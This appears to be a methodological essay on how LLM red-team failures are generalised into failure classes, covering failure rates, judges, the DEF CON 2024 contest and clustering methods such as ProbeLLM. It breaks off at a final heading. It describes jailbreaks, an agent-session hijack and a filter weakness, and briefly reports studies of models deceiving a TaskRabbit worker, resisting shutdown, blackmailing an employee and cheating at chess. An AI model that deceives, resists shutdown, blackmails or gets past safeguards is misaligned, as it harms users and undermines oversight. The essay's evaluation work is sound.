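# From individual red-team failures to claims about classes of failure

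## What it means to generalize from a failed test

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace it from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy and looked for holes in a plan, to computer security, where testers stage break-ins. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

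In a single test, a red teamer (a person or a program that writes prompts) sends an input to the target model, which is the AI model under test, and gets an output back. A judge then decides whether the output counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or a second language model with marking instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that any such judge only approximates, often poorly, what the testers mean by failure. A failure case is one input together with an output that the judge counted as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures.

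Failure cases are plentiful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 study that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models. But a list of exploits is of little use to a developer by itself, because blocking one exact prompt is easy and the next user will word it differently. The developer wants to know which other inputs, including ones nobody has tried, will make the model fail in the same way.

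A set of inputs like that is a failure class. Many papers call it a "failure mode", though some, such as *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reserve that term for failures that share an underlying error mechanism. Researchers often look for classes using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images, computed so that similar items lie close together. A tight cluster of failures suggests that they have something in common, but it doesn't establish that they do or that what they share matters.

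### The parts of a class claim

A class claim is a statement about how the target model behaves on a described class of inputs. A complete claim, to invent an example, might be that the June version of the model, at its default settings, cites a nonexistent court case in 5% of single attempts when a request for legal advice asks it to play a character, compared with 2.5% on comparable requests with no character, as judged by two lawyers. Most published claims are shorter, and each missing part can lead readers to interpret the claim differently.

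The description of the inputs has to be precise enough that two people given a new prompt would agree on whether it belongs. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives "complex problem solving" as an example of a bad description. It might cover many of a model's errors, but also many inputs that the model handles well.

The error in a failed test can be hard to name. The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed did not know what to do with an output that opens with a refusal and then complies, or with fictional bomb-making instructions that would endanger nobody. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, similarly found that a study of models that cheat at chess defined a "hack" loosely enough to include moves that were merely unexpected, which a model may make because it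 plays badly.

A failure rate needs a unit, such as the share of tries that fail or the share of prompts that fail at least once in a given number of tries. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail on one try and pass on the next. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if a prompt has a 1% chance of failing on each try, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one failure. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods. The method that scored 89% had 392 sampled outputs for each prompt, while the one that scored 31% had only one. "Fails on 5% of prompts" could describe results counted either way.

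The model version belongs in the claim because developers change models and because one name can cover several products. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 forms for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the forms have a standard field only for the model's name.

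The judge is another source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that under red-team conditions their accuracy often fell to near chance. A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still get both failure rates wrong. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail on half of all attempts, and a judge marks 80% of each model's outputs correctly, yet it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. The rates differ because the judge wrongly flags more of the first model's outputs as failures and misses more of the second model's real failures.

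### Five claims of rising strength

People who report a red-team finding may mean any of several things by it. In the invented legal example, they might mean:

1. The model can cite a fake case when it plays a character.
2. It does so at a given rate, say 5% of attempts.
3. It does so more often than on comparable requests with no character.
4. Playing a character is the reason it does so.
5. People who use the model will run into this.

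A single failure is enough to show that something can happen, provided that the record is complete. Summerfield and colleagues describe a well-known case in which the retellings were incomplete. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Later accounts seldom mention that the researcher, not the model, suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. The deception may well have occurred, but it shows less about the model on its own than the story implies.

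Unlike a report of a single failure, a failure rate covers inputs outside the test. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial. A 65% survival rate in the trial describes only the patients who took part, and inferring that 65% of future patients will survive is justified only if the trial patients resemble them. Red teamers pick prompts that they hope will make the model fail, and rarely try to make those prompts typical of any larger set.

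Claiming that a failure is more common in one setting than another requires measuring both. Summerfield and colleagues draw their warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers took this as a new compound word, but they had no estimate of how often such a striking pair of signs would occur by chance. Researchers in the field lost confidence when the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been cueing him without knowing it.

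Claims about causes need still more evidence, because a higher failure rate has many possible explanations. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to let itself be shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. One easy check, suggested by Summerfield and colleagues, is to run the same conflict with a harmless story, where the model is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, then contradictory instructions explain the result and shutdown has no special role.

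The claim about real use depends on who the users are and what they type. Summerfield and colleagues note that in a study where a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how common blackmail would be in an ordinary office. Tests can also lead people to underestimate harm in real use. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) likens red teaming to clinical trials that excluded women. Such a test can be valid for the people it covered but provide no evidence about anyone else, and according to the paper, the harms that current tests miss are mainly in non-English languages and non-Western settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it is harder to be confident in safeguards once a model interacts with other models, tools and people.

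The order of the five claims is a little loose. A company with good usage logs could know how often a failure reaches its users without knowing its cause. Still, evidence for a claim low on the list is almost never enough for one further up, and much of the confusion about red-team results comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

### Why failures alone cannot establish a class

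Suppose a red team sends a model 1,000 requests for legal advice, and 40 of them produce a fake court case. Thirty of those 40 requests used role-play, meaning they asked the model to play a character. That count alone doesn't show that role-play makes the model invent cases.

Whether it does depends on a number that appears nowhere in the list of failures, namely how many of the 1,000 prompts used role-play.

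| Role-play prompts | Failure rate with role-play | Failure rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 of 600 = 5% | 10 of 400 = 2.5% |
| 750 | 30 of 750 = 4% | 10 of 250 = 4% |
| 900 | 30 of 900 = 3.3% | 10 of 100 = 10% |

The 40 failure cases are identical in all three rows. With 600 role-play prompts, their failure rate is twice that of other prompts. With 750, the two rates are equal, because role-play accounts for three quarters of all prompts as well as three quarters of the failures. With 900, role-play prompts have the lower failure rate.

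The two quantities that people mix up here are the share of failures that have a feature and the failure rate among inputs that have it. Bayes' rule connects them:

failure rate with the feature = (share of failures with the feature × overall failure rate) ÷ share of all inputs with the feature

For the top row, this gives 0.75 × 0.04 ÷ 0.60 = 0.05. Inputs with a feature fail more often than average only when the feature is more common among the failures than among all the inputs. A claim about a class must be compared with the baseline rate, which is the failure rate on comparable inputs outside the class.

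Stringham and colleagues measure the two quantities separately. "Coverage" is the number of errors in a group divided by the total number of errors, and "error ratio" is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the table, coverage is 75% in every row, while the error ratio falls from 0.053 (30 wrong, 570 right) to 0.042 and then to 0.034. Stringham and colleagues want both measures to be high, because a group with a high error ratio but very few errors would not be worth teaching to users.

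A high error ratio in one group can mislead if nobody checks other groups. Stringham and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, and applied it to the older model GPT-3.5-turbo on exam questions. Two health subjects exceeded the cut-off and accounted for 36.7% of the errors, while every mathematics subject exceeded it. It is useful to know that the model is weak at mathematics, but a cut-off that flags every mathematics subject cannot identify one of them as a special weakness.

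Even with the denominators, a gap between 5% and 2.5% might be due to luck, which confidence intervals (ranges of rates that fit the sample) help assess, or to errors by the judge. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% with or without role-play, and an automated judge catches every real failure. If the judge also wrongly flags 4% of the sound role-play answers and 1.5% of the other sound answers, perhaps because in-character answers are unusual, it will report about 30 failures in 600 and 10 in 400. These counts match the top row of the table, but they don't reflect a real failure class.

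### Several descriptions fit the same failures

Even if the counts are sound and the failures form a real group, someone still has to say what the group is, and the failures will usually fit more than one description.

A model might get a quantity wrong in three harmless test cases, each a request in Portuguese to rescale a recipe from four people to six and set out the ingredients in a table. The cases share a language, a topic and a format, so the class of failure might be Portuguese prompts, recipes, tables, or any combination of these, such as Portuguese recipes in any format. That makes seven possible descriptions, and all of them fit the evidence. An eighth is that the model fails when a request requires multiplying by one and a half, which a tester could easily overlook because it doesn't concern language, topic or format.

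If a model has failed on three Portuguese recipe tables, a fourth such failure would not help show whether the cause is recipes, tables, Portuguese or the arithmetic. Embeddings would not help much either, because the three cases would probably lie close together whichever feature was responsible. It is more useful to test inputs for which these explanations predict different results. The model should fail on an English recipe in a table if the trouble lies with recipes or tables, and pass if it lies with Portuguese. It should pass on a Portuguese bus timetable if the trouble lies with recipes, and fail if it lies with tables or Portuguese. Doubling a recipe instead of multiplying it by 1.5 would test the arithmetic. Each variant needs several runs, because a model may pass or fail any one of them by chance.

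Successes are important evidence for how broadly to describe a failure. If the red team's log also holds fifty Portuguese prompts on other subjects that the model answered correctly, the description "Portuguese prompts" is probably too broad. Huang and colleagues use such evidence in their method by pairing failures at the edge of a group with the nearest inputs that the model got right. A log that keeps only the failures lacks this evidence.

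A developer who attributes the failure to Portuguese will collect Portuguese training data. But if the real problem was multiplying by one and a half, English-speaking cooks will still get the wrong amount of flour.

### Six views and three questions

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence a failure class needs, and their answers have led to different methods. Some hold that one failure that others can reproduce is enough, at least to show that a safeguard can break. Others define a class as a group of similar failures and find it by clustering. A third approach is to search labelled data for slices (subsets with a shared property) that have high error rates. Some researchers accept a class only if people or programs can use its description to produce new failures. Others require the failures to have a common cause, which they test by intervening on the input or the model. Statisticians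 who take a survey-sampling approach treat the class claim as an estimate that is only as good as the sampling plan.

Papers on methods for discovering classes of failure disagree on three questions. The first is whether the classes match real weaknesses in the model. The second is how the search affects the evidence, since red teamers concentrate on areas where the model fails. The third is whether a class found by testing one model with one judge also holds for other models, other judges and real use.

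## The view that one reproduced failure is enough

In computer security, a tester usually shows that a vulnerability exists with a single working attack, known as a proof of concept. Many red teamers apply the same standard to AI. If they can make a model fail and someone else can reproduce the failure, they think the developer should fix it, whatever the failure rate on other inputs.

Their case rests partly on logic. If a developer claims that an email agent never forwards passwords to strangers, one recorded case refutes the claim, while a thousand clean runs would not have proved it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes this asymmetry for computer security in general. A tester can observe that a system is insecure, but a system with no known hole may still have one that nobody has found.

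Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. A model might fail on only one prompt in 100,000, but an attacker who knows that prompt will use it every time and can pass it on. If the prompt succeeds only some of the time, the attacker can keep sending it until it works.

Waiting for broader evidence also delays fixes. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a way to take remote control of a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on the user's behalf. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Surveying similar attacks first would have left users exposed for longer without changing the decision to fix this one.

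Herley's argument also poses a problem for security testers. If no observation can show that a system is secure, none can show that a safeguard is unnecessary. Each new attack gives defenders a reason to add a safeguard, but nothing gives them a reason to remove one or a way to rank those they have. Herley also distinguishes what can happen from what will happen, and mentions using a six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Similarly, a developer can learn from a collection of proofs of concept what can go wrong, but not what to fix first.

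### How software security gets from one bug to its relatives

Software security catalogues individual failures and classes of failure separately. An entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records one vulnerability in one product. An entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes a type of mistake, such as failing to check that a number fits in the space reserved for it. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE weakness can be the root cause of many CVE vulnerabilities. CWE has several levels of abstraction, from "pillars" at the top down to "variants" that usually concern a single programming language or technology.

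The person who finds a bug doesn't have to work out its type before reporting it. The US National Vulnerability Database has historically added CWE labels to CVE records afterwards. So the security tester's view allows for classes, but they can be worked out after the report, while the repair is under way.

Variant analysis is the search for bugs similar to a known one. Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018) describes the procedure. Engineers find the root cause of a reported bug, write a query that matches code with the same fault, run it over the company's software and examine each match. They try to patch all the variants at once, because attackers may otherwise exploit the ones that remain.

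One of Microsoft's examples concerns overflow, which happens when a sum is too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small number. Programmers often check for this by testing whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers they added. With short numbers the check is useless, because the compiler first moves them into a larger space, where the sum doesn't wrap. One such check had caused memory corruption in the JavaScript engine of Microsoft's Edge browser. A query for this mistake matched any addition of two short numbers whose result was then compared with one of them, unless the programmer had explicitly shortened the result again. It found no further cases in that engine but several in other parts of Windows. A query based on a different Edge bug found four more vulnerabilities, all critical.

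A query like this is about as good as a class description gets, since a program can use it to decide whether any line of code belongs to the class. But writing one requires knowing the fault. In *Variant Analysis*, the security firm Trail of Bits tells analysts to begin with "why the code is wrong, not what it does". A red teamer with a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) knows what the model does but can usually only guess why. No line of code contains the mistake, so the tester has to look for related failures by writing more prompts, and the choice of prompts depends on the guess. This seems to be the weakest point in the analogy with software.

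### The DEF CON event of 2024

The two standards of evidence conflicted at a red-teaming contest in Las Vegas run by AI Village, a volunteer group that holds AI events at the hacking conference DEF CON. At the group's first Generative Red Team, in 2023, participants looked for single examples of models behaving badly. For the second, in August 2024, AI Village asked for "real model evaluations" instead.

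The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the judges' account of the event. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. To win, they had to show a need to change the model card, the public document in which developers set out a model's intended uses and measured performance.

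The judges graded reports on significance, evidence and consistency. In AI Village's *Rubric*, a report was significant if it showed a violation of the card serious enough to warrant changing the card or the model. For evidence, the judges wanted to know how many prompts the participant had used and how they had sampled and altered them. McGregor and colleagues summarise consistency as whether the behaviour violates the documentation, but the rubric defined it as whether a published evaluation already covered the case. Participants who contradicted an existing test faced a higher standard of proof, so the easiest way to win a prize was to report a well-supported violation in an area that nobody had tested.

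Most reports went back to their authors at the first stage of review because the flaw was insignificant. The most common reason was that the report gave a proof of concept for a known failure mode but no evidence of a systematic flaw. The judges already knew that people could get past the filter. They had warned in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* that they were "not interested in a small collection of jailbreak examples", and asked for things like "magic tokens" that would unlock a wide variety of hazardous prompts.

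AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only 100 guesses on average to find a failure. Unless we know how many attempts the tester made, one failure does little to distinguish a model that is 99% reliable from one that is 95% reliable.

Participants found this frustrating, and after half a day the judges changed the prizes. They raised the main award tenfold, to $500, for evidence that required a change to the card, and added a $50 award for a single valid prompt that violated it. The small award was meant to keep people going while they built a larger case. When the judges reassessed the earlier reports under the new rule, they paid more than 20 awards, mostly for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks were so easy to mass-produce that a participant could have collected $50 repeatedly without telling the judges anything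 new. At the end of the first day, the judges ruled that jailbreaks could win only the $500 award, which required a more general failure.

The contest software recorded every prompt and output, so a participant could not submit ten failures and hide the ninety successes that came with them. In several cases, spot checks showed that the argument in a report didn't match the data. But participants had to describe their verdicts in free text because they had no way to mark each output as safe or unsafe, so the log gave a reliable count of attempts but not of failures. McGregor and colleagues call a tool for marking outputs the most powerful possible addition.

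### Two participants

McGregor and colleagues describe a participant they call the "security engineer", who began with single-prompt jailbreaks that the judges rejected. The $50 awards encouraged him, but he was frustrated again when those awards were closed to jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic demonstrations that WildGuard could fail. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. The judges believe he would have given up without the small awards, but would not have done the larger work if those awards had stayed open to jailbreaks. This is one person's story, but it suggests that proofs of concept can be a useful first step even where they are poor final evidence.

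The "policy researcher" attacked the model card instead of the filter. The card could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice, and OLMo readily gave such advice, sometimes inventing the details. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a first-hand account by research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer, closely matches this case. Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, including an "AI Sanitation Bill" for Nevada, for which it supplied a bill number and a description. The first report contained eight prompts, with success statistics for each. The judges asked for 20, so Shea-Blymyer added 12 about other invented documents. The developers then added a warning about professional advice to the card, and the report won the prize for best single submission.

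This was much better evidence than one bad answer, but it left the boundaries of the class unclear. Twenty prompts about fictitious legal documents show that OLMo invents legal documents, but not that the problem is specific to law. The model might also have summarised a fictitious medical trial, and Shea-Blymyer reports no such comparison. The new warning covered professional advice in general, which is broader than the evidence. That matters little for a warning label, but it would matter for retraining, as in the example of the Portuguese recipes.

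### Vulnerabilities, flaws and the security tester's reply

These rulings relied on a distinction between a vulnerability and a flaw. In security, a vulnerability is something an attacker can exploit. The organisers counted any surprising behaviour outside what the designers said the model was for as a flaw, whether or not anyone could exploit it. McGregor and colleagues illustrate the difference with two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that chatbots had made up. No attacker was involved, but the lawyers, their clients and the court all suffered. The developer needs to know whether the model was failing at its known, expected rate or had a deeper problem with legal questions, and one bad brief isn't enough evidence to tell.

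Longpre and colleagues use the terms differently, treating "flaw" as the broadest term, which includes vulnerabilities. But the organisers' usage helps show where the disagreement lies. One counterexample refutes a promise that something will never happen. Shea-Blymyer recalls that the OLMo card contained promises of another kind, for example that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One toxic answer, or even many, would be consistent with that promise.

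A security tester could reply that the contest itself shows the value of individual reports. While processing them, the judges discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, which made jailbreaks easier. This setting is much closer to an ordinary software bug, and someone who traced one successful jailbreak through the system might have found it without any statistics.

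A second reply, about repair, comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. They are answering Google's argument that jailbreaks need long-term work and don't suit disclosure programmes. If they are right, a developer can act on a handful of cases before anyone has described the class or measured its failure rate. But they also report research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. With that many jailbreaks available, blocking the reported one achieves little unless the defence generalises, and the developer has to test that on jailbreaks that weren't among the examples.

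The security tester is right that one reproduced failure can justify an urgent repair. But reproducing one failure does not establish that the tester has found a class of failures, so the organisers had good reason to refuse to pay for a class.

### Reporting rules in 2025 and 2026

Current rules mostly accept single cases, with conditions that depend on the kind of failure. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems in its products. A report that outside text can hijack a user's agent qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold applies to repeated runs of one attack, so the tester need not show that other attacks work too. General jailbreaks are out of scope, though the company may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps".

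OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in biology, on different terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all five of its test questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward. Five questions are few for a claim about dangerous biology in general, but requiring answers to all five rules out a trick that depends on the wording of one question. The DEF CON judges' "magic tokens" would have qualified in much the same way, as single attacks with wide effects.

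Anthropic has proposed grading breadth instead of setting a threshold for it. Its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has four axes: capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability (Quartz, 2026). A narrow jailbreak could therefore still rate as serious if it gave attackers a large new capability.

The CVE system still mainly covers faults in the software around models. A working group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, and drafted a playbook on when such issues should get CVE numbers. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form from Longpre and colleagues, is more inclusive. It accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, and sorts them early on. A person with one worrying output can file it there without first proving that it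 is systematic.

Red-team manuals have moved towards measurement but still make use of individual exploits. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. In its summary of the manual, the security company NeuralTrust describes teams reporting attack success rates and turning each confirmed exploit into a detection rule and a regression test, which developers rerun whenever the system changes. Such a test will catch a known attack if it returns but may miss a reworded version.

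## The view that failure classes are groups of similar failures

Automated red teaming produces failures much faster than anyone can read them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at DeepMind in which a language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. Reading all of these failures at thirty seconds each would take nearly four working weeks.

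The argument for clustering is that if a model has a recurring weakness, the inputs that trigger it should resemble one another, so the failures should form clusters. A program can find the clusters, and a person can read a few examples from each. On this view, a failure class is one of these clusters, together with all the untried inputs that would belong to the same cluster.

In the usual procedure, the analyst computes an embedding of each failure, and an algorithm groups the embeddings that lie close together. A person or a language model then names each group, and someone reads a sample of its failures to check that the name fits.

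Most of the work described here uses one of two grouping algorithms. With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every failure ends up in a group, even a failure that resembles no other, and the algorithm produces k groups even if the points are scattered at random.

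HDBSCAN finds dense regions of points surrounded by sparser space. The analyst sets the minimum group size, and the algorithm determines the number of groups. It leaves points outside the dense regions unassigned, and analysts call these points noise. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, chose this family of algorithms because nobody knows in advance how many weak spots a model has, and because it can leave most attacks ungrouped.

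### Early clustering of red-team data

Perez and colleagues represented each failing question by the average of its word embeddings and used k-means to form 100 clusters, averaging about 184 questions each. One cluster held questions that invited bad behaviour, such as what the chatbot would steal if it could get away with it, or what it would do if it were invisible. The chatbot tended to play along, so Perez and colleagues concluded that its training data or instructions needed more examples of a speaker rejecting the other person's premise.

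Another of their clusters is less convincing. Its examples are questions about the chatbot's favourite thing about the user's body, favourite song lyric, favourite object to throw at older children and favourite curse word. These questions obviously share the word "favourite", and averaging word embeddings could have grouped them for that reason alone. Perez and colleagues also clustered only the failures, so the clusters can't show whether questions about favourites lead to failures unusually often.

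Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic mapped both successful and unsuccessful attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on a range of models and rated about 35% of the attacks successful. The researchers took embeddings from inside one of the models and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together. They coloured each point by the attack's success and marked the groups by hand. Because the map included unsuccessful attacks, the researchers could see that requests for advice on violence seemed to work more often than attempts to elicit offensive language.

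One group on the map contained 916 attacks, which were placed together because they made similar requests for personal information. When the researchers read the outputs that might contain such information, they found that some addresses were invented and that other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to check. Leaking a real address and inventing one are different failures that need different fixes.

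Dense regions can also reflect testers' habits. About 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by filling in a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group or thing. Attacks made from a template like that will probably form a tight cluster however the model responds.

People usually agree on what to call a cluster. *STAR* (2024) sorted red-team dialogues into 20 clusters, a number chosen so that people could inspect them all. Two reviewers labelled the clusters independently and disagreed about only two of the 20, which they settled with a third reviewer. But the reviewers were agreeing about what the dialogues have in common as texts, which may have little to do with why the model failed.

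Kour and colleagues, at IBM, tried to use each attack's outcome in the clustering. They put harmful questions to five models, had a scoring model rate each answer from 0 (harmful) to 1 (harmless), and looked for groups of similar questions that tend to get harmful answers, which they called "vulnerable semantic regions". They compared four procedures. The last column of the table gives the harmlessness of the five worst clusters each procedure found for one model, MPT-Instruct.

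| Procedure | How it works | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster, then filter | Group all questions by meaning, then keep the groups with low scores | 0.45 |
| Filter, then cluster | Discard the unsuccessful attacks, then group the rest | 0.31 |
| Combined distance | Treat questions as further apart if their answers were harmless | 0.16 |
| Score-matched merging | Merge neighbouring groups only if their scores are similar | 0.13 |

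Clustering first can hide a small weak spot inside a large group that the model mostly handles well. It also produces the same clusters for every model, because it ignores the answers. Filtering first removes the unsuccessful attacks needed to calculate a failure rate, as in the role-play example, so a region where most attacks failed can still look like a weakness.

The combined distance between two questions is their distance in meaning plus 0.1 times the sum of their harmlessness scores. Two questions with perfectly harmless answers therefore move 0.2 further apart, while two with the most harmful answers stay where they were. Clustering by this distance sometimes found no clusters. Score-matched merging found the most harmful clusters for four of the five models, partly because it forms groups using the same scores that the comparison uses to grade them.

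### Groups of topics or groups of errors

Kour and colleagues had a language model title each cluster from a varied sample of its questions. The titles include "How to commit violence" and "How can I steal without getting caught?" The examples under the second title include a request for pranks that might drive a rival out of a job, which isn't theft. Even where the titles fit, they name topics. One measure in the comparison gave procedures higher scores when their clusters matched the dataset's own harm labels, such as violence, which are also topics.

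The main objection to using clustering to find failure classes is that clusters of failing inputs will tend to match the subjects testers asked about, because embedding models place texts about the same thing close together. Suppose a model gives advice on theft in one case because it misses a euphemism, and in another because it accepts a fictional framing. The two failures will probably land in the same cluster. A question about drugs with the same fictional framing will land in a different cluster, although the error is the same. Nothing in the algorithm's output shows whether the failures in a cluster share an error or a subject.

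A topic can still be a good failure class if the model fails on it more often than on other inputs. Showing this requires failure rates, which slice discovery examines. But clustering inputs can't show that the model fails in the same way on every input in a cluster.

One reply is to embed a description of the error along with the request. In the Portuguese recipe example, an embedding of the request alone would be close to those of other recipes. With a description such as "scaled the quantities by the wrong factor" added, the failure may be closer to an English question about mixing paint. ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues' method, takes this approach.

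### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

ProbeLLM both searches for failures and groups them. It uses only questions with checkable answers, which avoids most disputes about what counts as a failure. The search starts from questions in five public benchmarks that cover academic knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the main experiments) then writes new questions, using web search and Python to help work out the right answers.

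The questions form two trees, in which each new question branches off an earlier one. For the broad tree, the program groups the existing questions, shows the question writer one example from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. For the local tree, the question writer makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing one named thing with another, and the program checks whether the target model still fails.

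At each step, the program has to choose which question to build on. It gives every candidate a score:

score = failure rate so far + β × √(ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to the candidate)

The failure rate is the share of new questions grown from the candidate that the target model got wrong. The second term raises the scores of candidates that the program has rarely tried, and β sets its weight. Suppose β is 1 and the parent question has had 14 visits. A candidate with 6 failures in 10 visits scores 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11. A candidate with 1 failure in 2 visits scores 0.50 + 1.15 = 1.65, so the program tries it next even though its failure rate is lower. The program uses the same kind of rule to choose between the broad and the local tree. Each target model gets 100 steps per benchmark, or 500 in all.

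### From ProbeLLM's failures to class descriptions

After the search, GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the right one and describes the error. The program joins the question and this description into one text and computes a single embedding for it. HDBSCAN then groups the embeddings.

Huang and colleagues accept that a cluster may still mix several errors or reflect a coincidence, so the program selects evidence before a language model writes the class description. It picks a few failures from the centre of the cluster, which should show the typical error, and adds the pairs of edge failures and nearby successes mentioned earlier, which should keep the description from being too broad. This clearly improves on naming a cluster from its failures alone, though the nearest success may differ from the failure in several ways. For very small clusters, the program instead gives the language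 model all the failures.

The published examples vary in how well they isolate an error. One covers roughly a single kind of error, slips in long chains of operations on 32-bit numbers, where a small early mistake makes everything after it wrong. Another, on database design, covers two errors. The target model stored authors' names in two places, and it wrote validity checks of a kind that standard SQL doesn't allow. The description suggests that both happen because the model copies familiar templates without checking them. That may be right, but the clustering doesn't test it.

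ProbeLLM finds many more clusters than the benchmarks do:

| Target model | Clusters from benchmark failures (average size) | Clusters from ProbeLLM failures (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30.3) | 10 (10.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) |

Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of a wider and more detailed range of weaknesses. When they pooled equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them, few clusters contained failures from both.

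But the search itself could produce much of this pattern. For Llama, the benchmark clusters contain 241 failures and the ProbeLLM clusters 239, so the difference is in how finely the failures are divided. The broad tree searches for new topics, which should produce more clusters if topic still influences the embedding. The local tree produces small variations on earlier questions, which probably creates some of the dense groups of similar failures that HDBSCAN then finds.

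Across 12 models, the number of clusters also rose with the error rate (correlation 0.86). Huang and colleagues read this as a sign that the cluster count reflects real diversity. A simpler explanation is that more failures give the algorithm more points to group.

Many failures fit no cluster. Across the five models for which Huang and colleagues give figures, HDBSCAN left between 31.7% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 50.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of failures as noise. Failures found by two earlier search methods were even harder to group. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share left as noise was 60.9% for AutoDetect and 77.2% for PAIR, compared with 37.0% for ProbeLLM, though PAIR was designed to break safeguards rather than map weaknesses.

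The algorithm rightly leaves these failures ungrouped, but "noise" is a poor name for them. A failure may be isolated because it was a fluke, or because the search never returned to that area. Perez and colleagues advised testers to examine small groups of failures as carefully as large ones, since a failure that is rare among generated questions may be more common in real use. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a developer who read only the class descriptions would miss half of the failures the search found.

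The groups also depend on the clustering settings. Huang and colleagues tried five values for each of HDBSCAN's two main settings. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of values, they calculated the fraction of all combinations in which the pair shared a cluster. The average was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the target model. They call this consistently high, which seems generous for the lower figure, since it means that pairs were apart in 45% of the combinations on average.

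### What people made of the clusters

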